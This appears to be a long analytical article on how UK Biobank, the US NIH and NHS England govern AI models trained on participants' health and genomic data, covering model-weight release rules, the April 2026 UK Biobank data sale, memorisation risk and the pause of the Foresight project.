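The researcher takes the event with the shortest wait as the next one, adds it to the history and runs the model again, repeating this until the invented patient dies or reaches a chosen age. If Joan's history stops at her heart attack, a thousand runs give a thousand possible futures, and the share that include a stroke is an estimate of her risk. Shmatko and colleagues used this method to project disease up to 20 years ahead. The method can also generate a complete synthetic history without starting from a real patient, and they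 trained another version of the model on synthetic histories alone.

| Clause in the AI policy | How it applies to Delphi-2M |
|---|---|
| The researcher may share the architecture | Shmatko and colleagues published their code |
| UK Biobank receives the weights and can supply them to approved researchers | Other researchers must apply through UK Biobank for the weights |
| No third-party release if the model can retrieve participants' data | Uncertain without an attack on the model |
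| No third-party release if it can generate equivalent data, including synthetic data | It generates synthetic histories |
| No third-party release if it can stand in for access to the records | Arguably it can, since its synthetic histories were good enough to train another model |
| No participant data in public generative models | Putting the weights online would probably break this |

So the policy does not allow the team to put the weights on a public website, and they didn't. Code in the open and weights behind the access process is what the clauses require for a model of this type. (The transfer to Denmark is also easy to fit in, as long as the people who ran the model there belonged to the approved project. A Danish hospital that wanted its own copy would be a third party.)

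The restriction follows from what Delphi-2M was built to do, so nobody had to establish whether it has memorised any real patient's records. A rough calculation suggests why that would be hard to settle by argument. The model's 2.2 million weights, at 32 bits each, come to about 70 million bits, or 175 for each of the 402,799 people in the training data. Specifying one of 1,256 diagnoses takes about 10 bits, and specifying a day in an 80-year life takes about 15. Used purely for storage and without compression, the weights could hold about seven dated diagnoses per person, with no room left for anything the model had learned. Delphi-2M is therefore very unlikely to hold everybody's full history. But one unusual history with ten diagnoses would take up only 250 bits, so the model's small size does not protect the few people whose records are easiest to recognise.

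HELICS, the model that turns random noise into new genomes, is an easier case. Its purpose is to generate synthetic participant-level data, so under UK Biobank's test researchers may not share it with third parties, however well it protects the people whose data it was trained on. The policy treats a good synthetic cohort much like a stolen real one, even though researchers might make synthetic cohorts so that people outside the access process can work with safe data.

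### How the data left the platform

On 14 April 2026 a researcher, presumably in China, who asked to stay anonymous emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was offering participants' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could already download, but three appeared to offer participant-level data.

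One listing advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials and exported the data. UK Biobank traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account in the same way.

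Nobody has fully explained the remaining listing. Its screenshot contained participant identifiers from a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when Beijing Chao-Yang obtained the seller's dataset, UK Biobank matched the data to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union.

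Exporting the data required no hacking. In August 2024 UK Biobank finished marking every file it supplied on its platform as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results for publication. The rules forbade them to turn participants' data into a "results" file, but no person or program checked for this. According to the committee, the people responsible altered the data and then exported them.

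Model weights are also files that researchers make, so a researcher could have exported a model trained on the platform by the same route, without anyone looking at it. A stolen model might also be harder to identify. UK Biobank traced the listings by comparing the data on offer with its internal records, and a weights file contains no participant identifiers to compare. Researchers must return their weights to UK Biobank, so it could match a stolen copy against the one it holds, unless someone had fine-tuned the copy first.

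UK Biobank knew before the breach that its platform lacked output checking. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until output checking was in place, and in February 2026 it began to procure an automated system. A month before the breach, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the platform as a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking" and pointed out that no independent body had assessed it against the Five Safes.

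The government's first account was confusing. On 23 April, the minister told MPs that this was "a legitimate download of legitimate data" and not a leak, but also said that the institutions had broken their terms of use (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). According to the committee, the people who exported the data at Second Xiangya and Tongji had no right to be on the platform.

The committee admits that some of its findings should be treated with caution. It relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and could verify little. It believes that nobody bought the data, but UK Biobank's contractor and the Beijing hospital both obtained datasets from sellers, so others could have done so too. An outside risk expert appointed by the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have found out about the sale without the tip-off.

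BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) calls the committee independent, which overstates its distance from UK Biobank. UK Biobank lists the members as three of its own trustees, two external members of its information governance committee and an independent cyber security expert. The secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who was also one of the executives the committee interviewed. The committee's report is still fairly critical of UK Biobank, especially over the delay in telling participants and the board.

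### Copies that remain elsewhere

Closing the platform on 23 April did not affect data that researchers had already downloaded. Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. By the committee's count, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download before the rules changed, and about 700 with expired contracts have not confirmed that they deleted the data. Another 200 or so hold exemptions from the 2024 restriction, typically until the end of 2026. Some exemptions went to imaging researchers, who had objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects still held downloaded data under valid contracts, and the last of them should finish by April 2027.

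For trained models, these copies may matter more than the platform. A model trained on a group's own servers never passes through an airlock, so the new output checks will not apply to it. UK Biobank intends to audit deletions, focusing on the highest-risk cases, but confirming that a group has deleted its records will not show whether the group's model still contains some of them.

Few participants withdrew after the breach. By 22 May UK Biobank had received 276 requests to withdraw and confirmed 158, while nine people had changed their minds and 109 had yet to decide. The confirmed withdrawals were about 0.04% of the 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact. Most of those who left chose the strictest level of withdrawal. The earlier stories about insurers led to 31 confirmed withdrawals and those about Chinese researchers to 166, so press reports of permitted access had resulted in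 slightly more confirmed withdrawals than the breach had by that date. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that people may mind who is allowed to use their data at least as much as they mind theft.

### A "reasonable prospect" and a self-assessment

Besides investigating the sale, the committee considered how someone might identify participants in future. It worried that an intruder could use a capable AI model to combine UK Biobank's records with social media posts and other public information. It was also concerned about the "reasonable prospect" that models trained on the records could reproduce them, and wanted a faster review of that problem.

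The committee's view that there is a reasonable prospect of retrieving participants' data from trained models is hard to reconcile with the AI policy, under which researchers must decide whether such retrieval is *possible*. Researchers who accept the committee's view would have to answer yes and could not give a model to a third party, while those who think the committee exaggerates can answer no and release the model. UK Biobank still leaves this judgement to each research group, although its board endorsed the committee's report.

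The committee probably put the point too broadly. It cited no experiments and did not distinguish a small regression from a model with billions of weights trained repeatedly on a few thousand genomes. But the lack of evidence is also an argument against letting research groups assess their own models, since a group that has not tested its model with attacks knows no more than the committee did.

There are reasons to leave the decision to researchers. They know how they built the model and how many times they trained it on each record, and their institution is answerable under the contract if they get it wrong. UK Biobank also has limited staff. It estimated that checking ordinary outputs by hand would take more than 80 full-time employees, and testing a model for memorisation is slower and more specialised than reading a table.

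Even so, researchers who know how to build a model may not know how to attack one. *Trust without safeguards*, published by BMJ Group, argues that "researchers are not experts in disclosure risk". This is why mature data services let researchers analyse data freely but have someone else approve what leaves. The argument covers all outputs, but it seems to apply most strongly to models. Researchers may also have an interest in releasing a model, since other groups are more likely to use and cite one they can download.

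A researcher who releases a model that has memorised a few rare histories would be making the same sort of mistake as the well-meaning researchers who published participants' data in code repositories. Those researchers had signed the contract but didn't notice that the files were included, and data are much harder to notice in a model. The April thefts are less comparable, because the people involved knew that they were breaking the rules.

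The committee's Recommendation 8 only partly addresses this. It proposes that UK Biobank and other research resources jointly commission outside research into the risk of re-identification, because the existing literature lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". The research would take account of the next generation of AI models and cover protective measures, such as differential privacy (adding measured noise so that no one person's data make much difference to the result) and homomorphic encryption (computing on data without decrypting them). The proposal is sensible, and other cohorts need the answers just as much. But it does not mention the AI policy, and it leaves researchers free to release models on their own judgement while the research goes on.

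Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the breach that oversight should continue after a custodian grants access, in proportion to the risk. For tables, this mostly means audit logs and checks on deletion. For models, UK Biobank can do something more useful, because researchers must already send it their weights. Before any group gives a model to outsiders, UK Biobank could test the returned copy by attacking it, or pay a specialist to do so. Only models intended for release would need this test, and they should be a small fraction of what the platform produces. This would be a modest change to the policy, and the researcher's own assessment could still serve as a first filter.

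### Where things stand in December 2026

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. In the summer, Collins announced in *UKB-RAP* (2026) that it would instead reopen in phases from September, and that every project would get a six-month extension. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied, and each institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletions. The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote that an independent security firm had cleared the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies.

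The approval had either arrived or looked close by 26 November, when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to discuss the dataset "reopening" in stages. The meeting, on 16 December, will cover what they may take off the platform. Under the plan that Collins set out, they may take nothing at first. A manual output check with limited capacity was due to follow before the end of the year, and an automated one by early 2027. However, the committee's more detailed timetable doesn't have the automated check starting until between April and June. New data releases have also stopped, and UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the likely date for the next one.

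As long as downloads remain disabled, groups can train a model on the platform but cannot export it. This protects participants better than the AI policy did. UK Biobank is also restricting uploads from untrusted sources, which could delay groups that want to fine-tune an existing foundation model on participants' data.

UK Biobank will face harder decisions when downloads resume. Its automated system is meant to ensure that results files contain no participant-level data. That should prevent a repeat of April's export, but UK Biobank has not explained how it would assess a file of model weights. Government requirements are tightening too. In July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out what the government expects of organisations that make genomic data available to approved users. The platform will also have to meet the department's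 rules for secure data environments, and UK Biobank hopes to be ready for NHS England's accreditation assessment by the end of 2027.

UK Biobank's AI policy has changed the least. In August 2026, two months after the board accepted the committee's report, the policy still left researchers to judge whether a trained model could reproduce participants' data.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has been looking into the breach since UK Biobank reported it on 17 April. UK Biobank answered the regulator's questions by the 5 May deadline. The regulator's criminal investigators opened a separate inquiry into whether a third party broke section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them. UK Biobank is not a suspect in that inquiry. Neither inquiry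 appears to have produced a public outcome so far.

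## The US National Institutes of Health: model weights treated as data

In March 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, began treating the weights of generative models trained on its restricted genomic data as a form of those data. Researchers can't publish the weights and have to destroy them when the project closes. NIH called this a temporary pause, but it still appears to be in force more than twenty months later. UK Biobank, by contrast, regards model weights as the researcher's property and lets the researcher judge whether a model is safe to release.

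### From consent form to data access

Most of the people whose genomes NIH holds joined separate studies run by different universities and hospitals, with their own consent forms. NIH therefore has to track what each group of participants agreed to. It does so under the Genomic Data Sharing Policy of August 2014, which replaced a narrower policy from 2007, according to The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules*. By 2014, researchers had shown that they could identify people from supposedly anonymous genomic datasets.

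First, staff at the institution that ran the study read the consent forms and certify to NIH which research the forms permit, using a short list of standard codes.

| Code | Research it permits | Does it cover training a general genomic model? |
|---|---|---|
| General research use (GRU) | Any research, within NIH's terms of access | Yes |
| Health, medical or biomedical (HMB) | Health research, but not the study of ancestry or population origins | Yes, if the aim is biomedical |
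| Disease-specific (DS) | Research related to a named disease | Probably not |

An institution can add modifiers to a code. Some set conditions, for example that only non-profit organisations may use the data or that an ethics board must approve each project. Another clarifies that permitted uses include developing methods and software. If participants in the same study consented to different uses, their data carry different codes.

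A researcher who wants the data files a Data Access Request describing the project, which an official at the researcher's institution also signs. An NIH data access committee then compares the description with the code. The reviewers are federal employees, which is part of how NIH's security standards for repositories define an NIH controlled-access repository (NIH, 2025). After approval, the Data Use Certification binds both the researcher and the institution to use the data only for the project described. They may not try to identify anyone or share the data with people not named in the request. Approval lasts a year and is renewable. When the project closes, they must destroy the data.

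### Can diabetes data train a general model?

In a hypothetical study, 8,000 people consented only to diabetes research. A lab wants to use their genomes to train a model that predicts hidden stretches of DNA. The lab could later adapt this model to any disease.

The committee should refuse, because the code limits the research to diabetes and a general model has a broader purpose, even if diabetes is one of its eventual uses. The lab could describe the project as diabetes research that begins with a general model. A careful committee would then ask what else the lab plans to do with the model, and a plan to use it for whatever turns out to be useful would not fit the code.

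The lab would be allowed to do a narrower project, such as training a model to estimate a person's risk of type 2 diabetes, or fine-tuning an existing general model on the 8,000 genomes for that task. But the fine-tuned weights would contain information learned from these participants' data. If the lab later adapted those weights to schizophrenia, then on NIH's view of weights it would be using diabetes data for schizophrenia research, which is close to what the Havasupai objected to. The methods modifier would let the lab test whether a new architecture works on these genomes, but it is a stretch to read it as permission to use the trained model on other diseases.

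A foundation model needs far more than 8,000 genomes, so the lab would want to pool datasets. Let $U_k$ be the set of uses that the consent for dataset $k$ allows. If the weights carry the limits of everything they learned from, the uses allowed for the model are

$$U_{\text{model}} = U_1 \cap U_2 \cap \dots \cap U_n$$

Adding the diabetes genomes to 200,000 others that participants had cleared for general research would restrict the whole model to diabetes research. Adding an asthma-only dataset as well would restrict it to research related to both diseases, of which there is very little. As with a participant's withdrawal, the lab could undo this only by retraining the model. NIH has not explicitly stated this limit on pooled data, but it follows from treating weights as data. The practical advice is to keep disease-specific datasets out of general models, even though some of them may be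 the best collections of patients with that disease.

### How well committees do this job

Committees seem to match projects to codes quickly and consistently. *A mechanism for controlled access to GWAS data* (Ramos, Din-Lovinescu and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the NIH committee that controlled access to data from six early genome-wide association studies. Through 2011, the committee received 945 requests and approved 749 (79%). The median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. About a quarter of the proposed uses were for developing methods, the closest equivalent to model training at the time.

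Ramos and colleagues also counted eight incidents in which approved users broke the conditions of use. Most were procedural, and none violated participants' confidentiality. This is a good record, although the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

The best evidence on consistency comes from *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (Cabili, Lawson and colleagues, 2021), which tested software at the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts. The software compares coded consent limits with coded research proposals. The researchers could encode 118 of 123 consent limits and all 52 proposals, and the software's decisions agreed with the human committee's in every case they tested.

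That result is reassuring about fairness, but rather worrying for anyone who relies on committees to catch a risky model. Software can reproduce the committee's decision because the decision depends on what the data will be used for, and not on the details that affect memorisation, which are how many parameters a model has and how often the lab will train it on each genome. Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 committee members around the world for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators of implementing automated decision support tools for genomic data access*. Members generally supported trials of such software but worried about losing human oversight. None of the three studies measured whether committee members can assess a machine-learning proposal.

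NIH's monitoring of researchers after approval looks weaker than the approval process itself. In its draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, NIH (2025) acknowledges that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that it develop procedures to monitor "proactively and comprehensively" whether researchers follow its rules on genomic data. The recommendation suggests that NIH doesn't yet do this. A rule that labs must delete their models depends heavily on such monitoring, because NIH's own databases don't show whether a weights file has been copied.

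### The notice of March 2025

NIH set out its position on models in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NOT-OD-25-081, 2025). It reminded researchers not to put controlled-access data into public AI tools, for example by pasting them into a chatbot. It also classed generative models, "including model parameters", as Data Derivatives, the certification's term for data that stem from the original dataset, apart from the summary information that researchers normally publish.

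A lab can train a generative model if NIH has approved that use, and it can publish the code, as UK Biobank's researchers can. Because NIH treats the weights as data, the lab can give them to a collaborator at another university only if the collaborator is also an approved user, and it can't post them on a public website. The lab also has to destroy the weights along with the data when the project closes.

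Until NIH issues further guidance, a lab that still needs its model can apply to renew the project. This is a sensible stopgap, but it gives a lab that has finished with the raw genomes a reason to keep the project open, which lets it keep the genomes too. The rule is meant to reduce exposure, but it could prolong exposure at some labs.

NIH writes in the notice that "sharing, retaining, or training" generative models on these data may risk disclosing them and "thus, violates" the rule against transferring data. Read literally, this sentence means that any lab that trains such a model breaks its contract, even if NIH approved its project. That is hard to reconcile with NIH's statement later in the notice that approved users may continue to develop models.

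The literal reading makes little sense. The rule forbids giving data to people the request does not name, and a lab that trains a model on its own approved computers has given nothing to anyone, even if the model creates a risk of disclosure. NIH more probably meant that training without its approval is a breach. Washington University in St. Louis read it this way within a week, advising its researchers in *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they could not train generative models on the data without NIH's approval. The National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, likewise tells approved users that they may continue. But NIH has not removed the sentence, and a cautious university lawyer could cite it. A lab whose approved request mentions only association testing would be wise to amend it before training anything.

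NIH added to the confusion in a short summary of the notice from May 2025, where it stated that the notice prohibits sharing these models without mentioning the exception for approved collaborators.

The notice also does not define "generative". HELICS, which produces whole synthetic genomes, would clearly qualify if trained on NIH data, and so would a language model that predicts the next DNA letter. A network that predicts only diabetes risk from a genome probably would not, although such networks can also memorise records, and its weights might still count as a derivative under the certification's general definition. Researchers have always published regression coefficients, and nobody seems to think NIH wants to stop them, but NIH has not said where between a regression and HELICS the rule changes.

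Software developers work under separate terms, which NIH revised in *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026). Approval lasts two years. Developers may not sell the data or any derivatives, and they must destroy both when approval ends. Developers who want to do research, including research on methods, must go through an ordinary data access committee, so a company can't easily avoid review by describing model training as infrastructure work. The terms give imputed datasets and single-letter DNA variants as examples of derivatives. NIH did not add models to these examples in the revision, which came a year after the notice.

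### A temporary pause with no end date

Two months after the notice, NIH asked for public advice in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). It explained that it had "temporarily paused" sharing and retention because generative tools may memorise and leak the data they were trained on. It did not list training as part of the pause, which supports the milder reading of the notice.

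NIH asked how serious the risk of leakage is, which privacy technologies reduce it and what else might help, but not whether participants' consent covers a shared model. It also had little direct evidence on genomes. Of the five works it cited, three deal with large language models and two with privacy techniques in healthcare.

The request closed on 16 July 2025. NIH includes the responses in its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, but does not appear to have issued the promised guidance by December 2026. When NIH updated its *Comment Form* in June 2026, it noted only that the request had closed. The March 2025 restrictions therefore presumably still apply to approved users.

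The main argument for the pause is that NIH can lift a restriction in a day if the risk turns out to be small, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In early 2025, NIH knew little about what these models retain from their training data, so pausing seems to have been a reasonable first response.

The argument against the pause is that it applies regardless of how risky a particular model is. A lab that adds strong privacy protection gains nothing under the rule, so the pause does little to encourage the techniques NIH was asking about. This objection is also stronger if the pause lasts two years rather than six months.

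*Transformer models in genomics*, a review of models like those the notice covers, warns that they may memorise individuals' haplotypes (runs of variants inherited together) and that an attacker can recover fragments of the training data. It also treats open release as a prerequisite for using these models in the clinic, because outsiders cannot audit or reproduce a model they cannot obtain. To address both concerns, *Regulating genome language models* proposes that developers obtain a certificate designed for genomic models and combine it with technical safeguards before releasing a model openly. For NIH, this would mean setting the requirements a model must meet, which its guidance does not yet do.

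In October 2026, NIH announced that it was working with the Department of Energy, the research organisation Biohub and others on data for AI models ("Super Intelligence" in the administration's terminology) that predict how cells and biological systems respond to disease (NIH, 2026). They plan to use existing biomedical data. If that includes controlled-access genomes, NIH will need to decide who may hold the resulting weights.

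### The draft policy of December 2025

NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy, part of a wider proposed overhaul of its data rules, would require NIH-funded researchers to put 11 types of human data behind access controls, including genomic, protein and personal health data and images of the face or head. Researchers could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it. A website that only asks users to register would not count as controlled access.

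The draft would also extend the Genomic Data Sharing Policy to any human genomic data from 100 or more people. Researchers could share genomic data from samples collected after 2015 only if the participant, or a relative or legal representative if the participant could not consent, had actively consented to future research.

Neither the draft requirements nor the proposed changes to the genomic policy mention AI models, so whether they would cover weights is a matter of interpretation. The draft defines genomic data as data "representing the nucleic acid sequences" in a human cell, and it is debatable whether a model's parameters represent anyone's sequence. The draft's instruction to consider controls for any data already limited by an agreement would be a simpler basis for covering weights. However, weights trained under a Data Use Certification carry such limits only because of the 2025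 notice, so this basis depends on a temporary rule.

The comment period ended in March 2026. Academic bodies mostly supported the policy's aims but disliked parts of its method. CASC (2026), a coalition of university computing centres, strongly backed clearer rules for protecting participants but wanted parts of the policy refined. FABBS (2026), which represents behavioural and brain scientists, warned of unintended consequences. The University of California wanted substantial clarification and more consultation before NIH finalised the policy.

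In the comment most relevant to trained models, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments, and to base its rules on risk rather than on rigid categories of data. This is a more modest request than open release, because labs would keep models behind the same access controls as the data. Other researchers could still find and check the models there, and models would no longer be lost when a project closes, which is the worst feature of the present rule.

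### The cost to reproducibility, and some ways to reduce it

Suppose a lab reports that its model predicts harmful mutations better than any other. Another group that wants to check this can read the code, apply for the same data and train its own copy, at considerable expense. But the original weights may no longer exist, so if the copy performs worse, nobody will know whether the original result was wrong or the second group made a mistake.

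Even while the model weights exist, NIH approval may not be enough to get them. The notice makes an exception for "collaborators who are also Approved Users", and an independent critic is not a collaborator. On a strict reading, the lab must refuse such critics, who are the people best placed to find errors, as well as security researchers who want to attack the model and measure what it leaks. NIH asked for evidence of such leaks in 2025.

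Defenders of the pause can reply that most labs don't share their models anyway. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* examined 268 studies in leading radiology journals and found that only 13 of the 113 that used deep learning (11.5%) had shared the model. The figure for traditional regression models was 73%, presumably because a regression model can be published as a table. One journal required authors to disclose their code. Of its 21 deep learning studies, two-thirds did so, but only 2 shared a model. NIH's pause can't explain these low rates in radiology. Still, low rates are a weak reason to forbid sharing, and the figures suggest that labs will not share models widely unless someone asks them to.

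Other teams allow access short of full release. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) restricts its model's weights to research groups that hold the same data licences as its developers. This resembles NIH's rule but doesn't require collaboration, and it lets a critic with the right licences test the original model. Stanford lets users train generative models on the wearable-device data in *OpenMHC* (2026) only if nobody can obtain or recreate the data from those models. This condition is closer to what participants care about, but it has the same weakness as UK Biobank's policy, because somebody has to establish that each model meets it.

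NIH already accepts some measurable risk in other kinds of output, since it allows researchers to openly publish many summary statistics from genome-wide association studies. *Quantifying Membership Inference Risks in Genomic Data Sharing* (2026) estimates that when these releases cover 1,000 to 5,000 variants, a standard statistical test for membership correctly identifies roughly 39% to 59% of the people in the dataset (the test's statistical power). The study finds comparable or lower risk from sharing compressed summaries of each person's genome with noise added, and proposes that institutions estimate the risk for each dataset before release.

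Comparing model weights with these compressed summaries makes an unconditional ban on releasing weights harder to justify. If NIH tolerates a known level of membership risk in a table because the table is useful, it could also set a limit for models and let labs try to meet it. The comparison doesn't show that releasing weights is safe, because generative models, unlike the summaries, might also output stretches of sequence.

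Another option is to let people use a model without holding it, and NIH has done something similar for years. Most genetic tests measure only a fraction of a person's variants, and researchers fill in the rest by comparing the results with a reference panel of fully sequenced genomes, a step called imputation. The TOPMed Imputation Server, built on data from an NIH heart and lung programme, lets researchers upload their incomplete genotypes and get encrypted results back. The server deletes the data after seven days, and the reference genomes never leave it. In the December 2025 draft, NIH asked whether approved users should be able to run such servers, provided that they guard against known attacks and meet NIH's security standards, and that a federal agency funds or operates the server.

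Those three conditions would transfer to a generative genomic model with little change. A lab could leave the weights on a secure server after its project closed, and other scientists could send it sequences and receive predictions. Critics could check the published results on the original model. If someone found a leak, the server's operator could limit the number of queries or shut the service down, which would be impossible with a downloaded file. Hosting would not remove the risk of a leak, since an attacker can learn much from a model's answers alone. Someone would also have to pay for the server indefinitely.

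## Foresight: a model trained on the records of 57 million NHS patients

UK Biobank and NIH both rely on consent forms, even if the wording is broad. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained Foresight on data about almost everyone in England without asking the patients. The most disputed data were coded records from GP surgeries, which the government ordered to be collected in 2020 under a legal direction limited to COVID-19 purposes. Instead of consent, patients had to rely on that limit and on any review of how their data were used. In June 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service there, paused the project after doctors' leaders questioned whether the limit had been respected.

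### A language model for medical histories

The first version came from King's and learned from clinical notes. *Foresight* (2022) drew on the free text of records at two London hospital trusts and on a public American dataset of intensive care patients, using software that picked out the medical concepts. The national version has no notes. Ellershaw (2025), in *Foresight*, a set of slides by one of the developers, explains that it reads only coded events, such as diagnoses, operations and medicines. The researchers turned each patient's record into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of about 40,000. The sequence contains fixed facts about the person, the medical codes and markers of calendar time. For a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the model computes

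$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and training adjusts the weights to make this probability as high as possible for real histories. Delphi-2M, by comparison, works out waiting times from daily rates. Putting calendar time into the sequence makes sense for a pandemic, since a cough in April 2020 meant something different from a cough a year earlier.

If Joan lives in England, her records are probably in Foresight's training data, and would be even if she had never joined UK Biobank. The data run from November 2018 to December 2023, so they would include her heart attack at 65. Her diabetes was diagnosed before that period, but later prescriptions for it would appear. To forecast her health, the researchers would sample many continuations of her history, as with Delphi-2M.

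Foresight uses the design of Llama 2, Meta's language model, but it started from random weights, so it learned nothing from internet text. It has 243 million weights, about 110 times as many as Delphi-2M. Training took four days on eight Nvidia A10 chips, or 768 chip-hours, which is tiny compared with the training of commercial language models.

In *Foresight-SDE*, Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues describe Foresight's computing cluster as the first with multiple graphics chips inside NHS England's secure research environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, neither company could see the data, the model or its outputs.

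The developers linked eight datasets, including GP records, hospital admissions and COVID-19 vaccinations. The sources disagree on how much data this came to.

| Source | People | Medical events | Events per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellershaw | 57 million | About 8 billion | About 140 |
| NHS England | 57 million | Over 10 billion | Over 175 |
| Ellershaw and colleagues | 51 million | 13 billion | About 255 |

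None of them explains the differences. They may describe different extracts or count events differently, for example by including or excluding tokens for the year. The headline figure of 57 million is roughly the population of England, so it is probably better read as "nearly everyone" than as an exact count of training records.

The model and its predictions had to stay inside the secure environment, under the same agreement as the data. Results could leave only after NHS staff had checked that they did not identify a patient. These rules were much stricter than UK Biobank's export rules at the time, and stricter even than NIH's, which allow an approved lab to hold the weights itself.

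### Who approved the project

The GP records came from GP Data for Pandemic Planning and Research, an emergency collection that still runs. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) by the privacy campaigners medConfidential, describes it as the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out of sharing it. A similar programme for general planning and research, launched in 2021, collapsed within weeks. medConfidential (2025) argued in an October letter that the only difference between the two was the "pandemic only" promise. This is a campaigner's summary, but it shows why the promise mattered so much to doctors. The promise was also a legal limit, and NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) confirms that until this year the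 data could go only to COVID-19 research.

Foresight got access to patient records through an umbrella agreement. In 2020 a consortium of universities began studying COVID-19 and heart disease under a data sharing agreement with NHS England. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), brought the consortium together. Researchers with a new idea applied to the centre's own Approvals and Oversight Board instead of seeking a new agreement. The board took about a month on average to approve or reject a project, and members of the public helped review proposals. medConfidential counted more than a hundred projects that used this route, including Foresight, which began in 2023.

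NHS England told Digital Health News that its GP Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the agreement (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The group includes members from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). But the two bodies' joint IT committee said it had not known that GP data collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train an AI model.

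Both statements can be true. In minutes that medConfidential quotes, NHS England says the group discussed the application in June 2020 and July 2021. Nobody had yet proposed training a generative model under it. medConfidential found no sign in the published minutes that the group, or NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data, reviewed Foresight itself before the launch. If neither did, the GPs' representatives had agreed to a programme of COVID-19 research, and a board they did not sit on decided that Foresight belonged in it.

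medConfidential accuses HDR UK of deceiving NHS England and the public. The evidence it offers doesn't require anything so deliberate. HDR UK lists the project in its own public register, where HDR UK's *CCU078* gives the title as "Foresight: a generative AI model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". But a GP who wanted to know what was happening to patients' records would more naturally have looked at NHS England's register, which according to medConfidential showed the umbrella agreement and not the projects under it. An arrangement that made sense in the spring of 2020, when researchers needed answers within weeks, had stayed in place for five years.

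NHS England seems to have reached a similar view. According to medConfidential's account of the minutes, it ended the centre's power to approve projects on 5 June 2025 and sent the pending ones to the Advisory Group for Data. A week later, the group declined to support most of them. Some may have failed because their applications were written for a different board, and medConfidential has an interest in reading the minutes harshly. Still, with most of the pending projects failing, the two reviews probably applied different standards.

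### The complaint and the pause

The developers announced Foresight in May 2025, with supportive quotes from two cabinet ministers. On 29 May the joint GP committee emailed NHS England, recommending that it refer itself to the ICO and pause the project in the meantime. By 4 June NHS England had agreed to a pause.

Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* has the fullest statements from doctors' representatives. David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said that GPs are data controllers, who are legally answerable for how and why their patients' records are used. She wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". She also said patients must be able to trust that nobody will use their data beyond what they have given permission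 for. That is slightly inaccurate, because surgeries had to hand the records over and patients had given no permission for the collection. The doctors have a stronger complaint on their own behalf, because they had supplied confidential records for one purpose and learned from the news that researchers had used them for another.

NHS England replied that its data protection officer would review the project. This fell short of the committee's request because the officer works for NHS England, whose decision was in question. The ICO did become involved and corresponded with NHS England about Foresight. In September 2025 it released part of this correspondence and withheld the rest (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

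The ICO's investigation report does not seem to be public. The only public account of what the ICO concluded is in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a 2026 post mainly about another project. According to the post, the ICO considered NHS England, not HDR UK, to be the data controller for Foresight. The post also says that the ICO accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project but found that HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules.

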